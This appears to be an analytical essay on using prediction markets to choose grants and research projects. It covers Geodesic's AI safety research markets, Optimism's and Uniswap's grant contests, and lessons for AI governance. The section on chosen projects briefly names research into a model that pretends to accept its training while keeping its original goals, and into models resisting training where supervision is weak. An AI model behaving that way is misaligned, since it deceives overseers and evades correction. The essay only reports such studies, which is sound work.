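The averaging caused a bigger problem. Geodesic used the forecasts for conference acceptance and citations without multiplying them by the chance that there would be a paper at all. Bolton Bailey, who had run the coin market on Manifold, asked about two hypothetical projects:

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a paper | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of acceptance, if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
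| Chance of 10 citations, if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
| Total of these forecasts | 180 | **220** |
| Total of the overall chances | **160** | 60 |

Geodesic confirmed that B would win. It wanted totals that people could check at a glance. It also thought such cases were unlikely, because a small team can usually produce a paper in nine months.

Less extreme numbers can cause the same error. Suppose one project has a 90 per cent chance of producing a paper, and any paper it produces has a 35 per cent chance of acceptance and a 35 per cent chance of ten citations. Another has a 50 per cent chance of producing a paper, with 60 per cent chances of acceptance and ten citations if it does. Adding the three forecasts for each project gives the second the win by 170 to 160, although its overall chances add up to 110, compared with 153 for the first. This rule favours teams that publish only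 when their results are impressive. Geodesic could have avoided the problem by multiplying the acceptance and citation forecasts by the chance of a paper before adding them.

### What happened to the chosen projects

The first winner, Goal Crystallisation, studied whether an AI model that only pretends to accept its training keeps its original goals. The second studied whether language models can monitor their own predictions. The third examined whether models can learn where people supervise them well and resist applying their training elsewhere. JasonB, one of the organisers, announced that Geodesic would cancel the markets for the other six projects and keep the winners' markets locked until it could settle them.

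The deadlines for forum posts and papers have passed, but it is unclear how those markets settled. *A post mortem for my goal crystallisation project* reports that the team could not reach a positive result and shut the project down. The traders may still have chosen well, since good research proposals often fail.

The post mortem appeared on LessWrong, so it could count towards the first outcome if it met the deadline and received 50 upvotes. Counting it would make some sense, because an honest account of a failure can save other researchers months of work. But the five outcomes measure publication and attention, not whether the research makes AI safer. Geodesic could test their convergent validity by having researchers who did not trade grade the finished projects.

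### Could someone game the votes?

A commenter on LessWrong warned that using vote thresholds as targets encourages people to exploit loopholes in the forum's voting system, moderation and norms. The commenter thought Geodesic's trial was harmless, but expected worse posts and more work for moderators if such markets became common.

Geodesic replied that the votes were "only being used as a measure, not as a target", because mentors and students gained nothing extra from a popular post. It also had very few ideas to choose from, and used several metrics so that none would dominate.

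The small number of proposals did help. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, the best of four proposals would score about 0.7 points more on the metric than it delivers, compared with 1.8 for the best of 100. The claim about incentives is weaker. When someone asked whether Geodesic would randomise some choices to avoid decision selection bias, JasonB said this was unnecessary, partly because the mentors were trading in the markets. A mentor who had bet on her own project would win play money if its post reached 50 upvotes.

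Geodesic pointed out that anyone who had bet against a post would have the opposite incentive. But mentors, unlike most traders, can influence what a post says, when it appears and who hears about it.

Geodesic also planned to cancel any market that someone had seriously and obviously manipulated, if it could not repair the damage. This would let a losing trader recover his stake by manipulating the votes obviously enough to get the market cancelled. Where the forum's moderators can identify the suspicious votes, it would be safer to remove them and settle the market on the rest.

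### Optimism's grants contest

Optimism, whose voters had earlier weighted 16 metrics for Retro Funding, ran a larger contest from March to June 2025. It asked its Grants Council, a committee that regularly awards grants, and traders in markets run by the company Butter to each choose five projects from the same list of 22. Each chosen project would receive 100,000 of the network's OP tokens.

The metric was growth in "total value locked", the value of the assets people have deposited in a project's software. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* defines growth as the change in the seven-day average between 20 March and 12 June. A late start had shortened this period to 84 days. The metric covered deposits on 11 named blockchains in Optimism's "Superchain" network, in dollars, as reported by the data site DefiLlama.

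Traders used free play tokens. Optimism gave more of them to people with a record in its governance and offered real OP to the best forecasters. It removed 4,122 suspected bots, about nine in ten sign-ups, leaving 430 forecasters, who made 5,898 trades.

| Rank | Traders' choice and forecast growth | Grants Council's choice and score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rocket Pool, $59 million | Extra Finance, 34 |
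| 2 | SuperForm, $48 million | Rocket Pool, 27 |
| 3 | Balancer & Beets, $47 million | SuperForm, 26 |
| 4 | Avantis, $44 million | Gyroscope, 19 |
| 5 | Polynomial, $41.2 million | Reservoir, 17 |
| 6 | Silo, $41.2 million | Balancer & Beets, 16 |

Deposits in the traders' five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than those in the Council's top five. Both groups chose Rocket Pool and SuperForm, so the difference came from the other three projects on each side. Most of it came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the Council's top five by one point. If the Council had scored it slightly higher, it would have been on both lists and most of futarchy's advantage would have disappeared.

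The traders picked the two projects with the most growth, but also the worst performer on either list. Optimism suggests that the traders were more willing to take risks than the Council. The prizes may have encouraged this, since a trader with free tokens lost nothing by finishing last and could win OP by finishing near the top. The pattern could also be chance, since each list had only three projects that the other didn't.

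### Why Rocket Pool scored zero

Traders expected Rocket Pool to gain more than any other project, but its Superchain deposits stayed at zero. Rocket Pool issues a token called rETH to people who stake ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Optimism thinks people confused attracting rETH to the Superchain with increasing deposits in Rocket Pool's own software there. Only the second counted toward the metric. One Council voter wrote that two of the Council's choices apparently had no way to gain deposits under this definition.

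The traders made a mistake, because they could have seen from the definition that $59 million was far too high. But the metric was also flawed. With correct prices, Rocket Pool would have lost to every project with expected growth, even if its grant would have attracted the most money to the Superchain.

An organisation can look for this kind of fault before it opens a market by calculating each project's current score and asking the team how a successful grant would change it. If a worthwhile grant would leave the score unchanged, the organisation needs to revise the metric or exclude the project from the contest.

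### Forecasts that were $200 million too high

The forecasts for the traders' five projects add up to about $239 million. Optimism found that they were about $200 million too high, and a Council voter put the actual gain at about $31 million. Optimism offers several explanations. Traders used play money, so they lost no real money on inflated forecasts, and some may have bought shares to win a grant for their favourite project. The markets also started with 50 million play tokens of liquidity, which may have anchored people's estimates. The ten highest forecasts all lay between $37 million and $59 million, which fits the anchoring explanation.

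Overestimating every project equally would not change the ranking, but traders could change it by buying shares to help a favourite. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* reports that the fifth-place project had an average price of 0.41237 and the sixth-place project 0.41201. Very little extra buying could have decided who received that grant. Hanson's rule requires a clear price difference, so it would probably not have chosen between them.

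Using real money would make careless forecasts expensive and might discourage people from opening thousands of fake accounts. But a team could still profit by buying its own shares, like the proposer who sold useless advice.

### Growth that had little to do with the grants

A Council member raised a different problem, which better traders could not have fixed. The member argued in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* that most of the growth came from rising prices and that Balancer & Beets had lost value when measured in ether.

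Suppose a project starts with deposits of 10,000 ether at $2,000 each and ends with 9,000 at $2,600. The dollar value of its deposits rises from $20 million to $23.4 million, even though it holds a tenth less ether. If Optimism measured everything in ether, a project whose deposits are in dollar-linked tokens would seem to shrink whenever the price of ether rose. Optimism could avoid both problems by valuing all deposits at the prices on the first day, so that only deposits and withdrawals would change the score.

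The Council member also argued that deposits are a poor proxy for whether a grant was effective. The Council had given Beets a low score because it used its OP inefficiently, but the project still counted as a success for futarchy.

Optimism's impact analysis supports part of this criticism. It compared the five projects the traders funded with the other 17, using daily data from December 2024 to June 2025. The grants seemed to increase deposits until Optimism accounted for each project's growth before the grants. The effect was then still positive but no longer statistically significant.

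There were too few projects to show that the grants achieved nothing. Five of the 17 comparison projects had also received 100,000 OP each from the Council, which could have hidden part of any effect the grants had.

The question given to traders made it easy to reward growth that would have happened anyway. They estimated how much each project would grow with a grant, but not how much it would grow without one. If *V* is the growth in deposits, Optimism ranked the projects by

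E[*V* | funded],

while the expected effect of a grant is

E[*V* | funded] − E[*V* | not funded].

Suppose project C would grow by $50 million with a grant and $48 million without one. Project D would grow by $20 million with a grant and $5 million without one. Optimism's rule would choose C, although the grant would add only $2 million to C's growth and would add $15 million to D's.

The Council was also a weak standard of comparison, because the contest did not reflect its normal work. One of its voters complained that members had received little more than names on a spreadsheet, with no plans for spending the grants, and admitted leaving some votes blank. The voter suggested comparing futarchy with random choices from the list. Optimism replied that the Council had been free to run its usual application process, which collects more information.

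### A pilot with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which had been a partner in Optimism's experiment, asked a better question in its own pilot in July 2025. Four lending projects (Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus) competed for $100,000 to attract deposits on Unichain, one of the Superchain's blockchains. Each project published the deposits it expected to attract with the grant and without it. Traders bet real money on both amounts, and the project with the largest difference between them won.

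Geer (2025), writing for the Foundation, reports that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 over five days and that Morpho won. At settlement 30 days later, Morpho's deposits had averaged $207 million for the period, 11.8 per cent more than expected, which implies an expected figure of about $185 million.

That result shows that Morpho did better than forecast, but not how much the grant helped. Nobody can observe what Morpho would have held without the grant, so traders who guessed that figure badly would normally get a refund.

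This creates an opportunity for fraud. A team could sell shares in its own unfunded result for far less than they were worth, which would make the grant look more effective. The exchange would refund those trades if the project won, so the team would lose money only if the trick failed. Geer mentions the need for stronger safeguards against insider bias. Occasionally withholding the winner's grant at random would mean the team risked some loss even when the trick worked, and would provide evidence of what happens without a grant.

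The Foundation also measured Morpho's deposits over the same 30 days in which Morpho spent its grant on a rewards campaign, so the metric could not show whether people left their money there after the rewards ended. The Uniswap Foundation's earlier announcement, *Grant opportunity USD900k available for Unichain lending protocols through Conditional Funding Markets*, had described forecasts over three months. A second measurement after three months would have distinguished lasting growth from deposits that stayed only for the rewards.

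The pilot was also expensive for a decision of this size. The Uniswap Foundation (2025) lists $250,000 committed to Butter for its work on these markets, two and a half times the value of the grant. Later decisions could share that cost. The Uniswap Foundation's *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs* describes a planned second round with two more grants of $400,000 each and $100,000 in subsidies for traders and liquidity providers. If the subsidies were separate from Butter's funding, the two costs would equal 39 per cent of the $900,000 in grants planned across both rounds.

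### How much evidence a fair test needs

*Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) reports that a simulated futarchy agreed with the past decisions studied at VitaDAO, an online organisation that funds biomedical research. The researchers estimated each proposal's expected results themselves instead of having people trade. They did this after the outcomes were known, and compared the results with a cautious estimate of what would have happened if the proposal had been rejected. They were also active in the same research community and knew how its members had voted. The agreement is therefore very weak evidence of what a real market would have chosen.

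Their choice of metrics is more useful. They rejected token prices, partly because small science organisations' tokens rarely trade, and gave each proposal its own measure, such as the amount of capital raised or whether a new company had started. These measures fit each project better, but an organisation with a limited budget would still need a common scale to choose between raising $4 million and starting a company.

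Live trials provide better evidence, but they need many more decisions. Suppose a futarchy's choice turns out better than a committee's 60 per cent of the time. A test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would need about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. In Optimism's contest, each side chose only three projects that the other did not, and changes in cryptocurrency prices could affect all of them at once.

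### Applying the lessons to AI

More decisions and real money would not correct the questions these organisations asked. A community that governs AI could easily repeat their mistakes, because AI systems also improve for reasons unrelated to its decisions. Suppose the invented community's supplier is about to release a model that will raise accuracy from 80 to 84 whatever members do. If traders still expect 86 under R, the proposal to use better factual data, its benefit is two points, not six. Members therefore need to compare R's price with the price for leaving the assistant alone, as Hanson's rule requires, rather than with today's score.

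Changes to a test, such as Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath, can raise scores, just as a rise in the price of ether raises the dollar value of deposits. If the invented community's auditor has to correct a question, she should also rescore the old version of the assistant so that members can see how much of the increase came from the correction.

The invented community's plan to delete conversations after a month has the same problem Rocket Pool had, because it would not raise a satisfaction metric. Members could discover this by checking proposals against the metric before trading, then either add a measure of privacy to the metric or decide on the plan by an ordinary vote.

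Funding AI safety research is harder, because the results may not appear in anything easy to measure. A developer might adopt a better way to monitor its models without anyone citing the paper that described it. A funder could have an independent panel grade the research two years later, based on which methods developers used, and let traders bet on the grades beforehand. The funder should ask for forecasts both with and without funding, since a strong team may do the work anyway.

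The funder should also publish the panel's grades for each project, with reasons. Critics of Optimism's contest could recalculate its results in ether because the deposit data were public. Outsiders could not check an AI safety grade this way if they saw only the final average.
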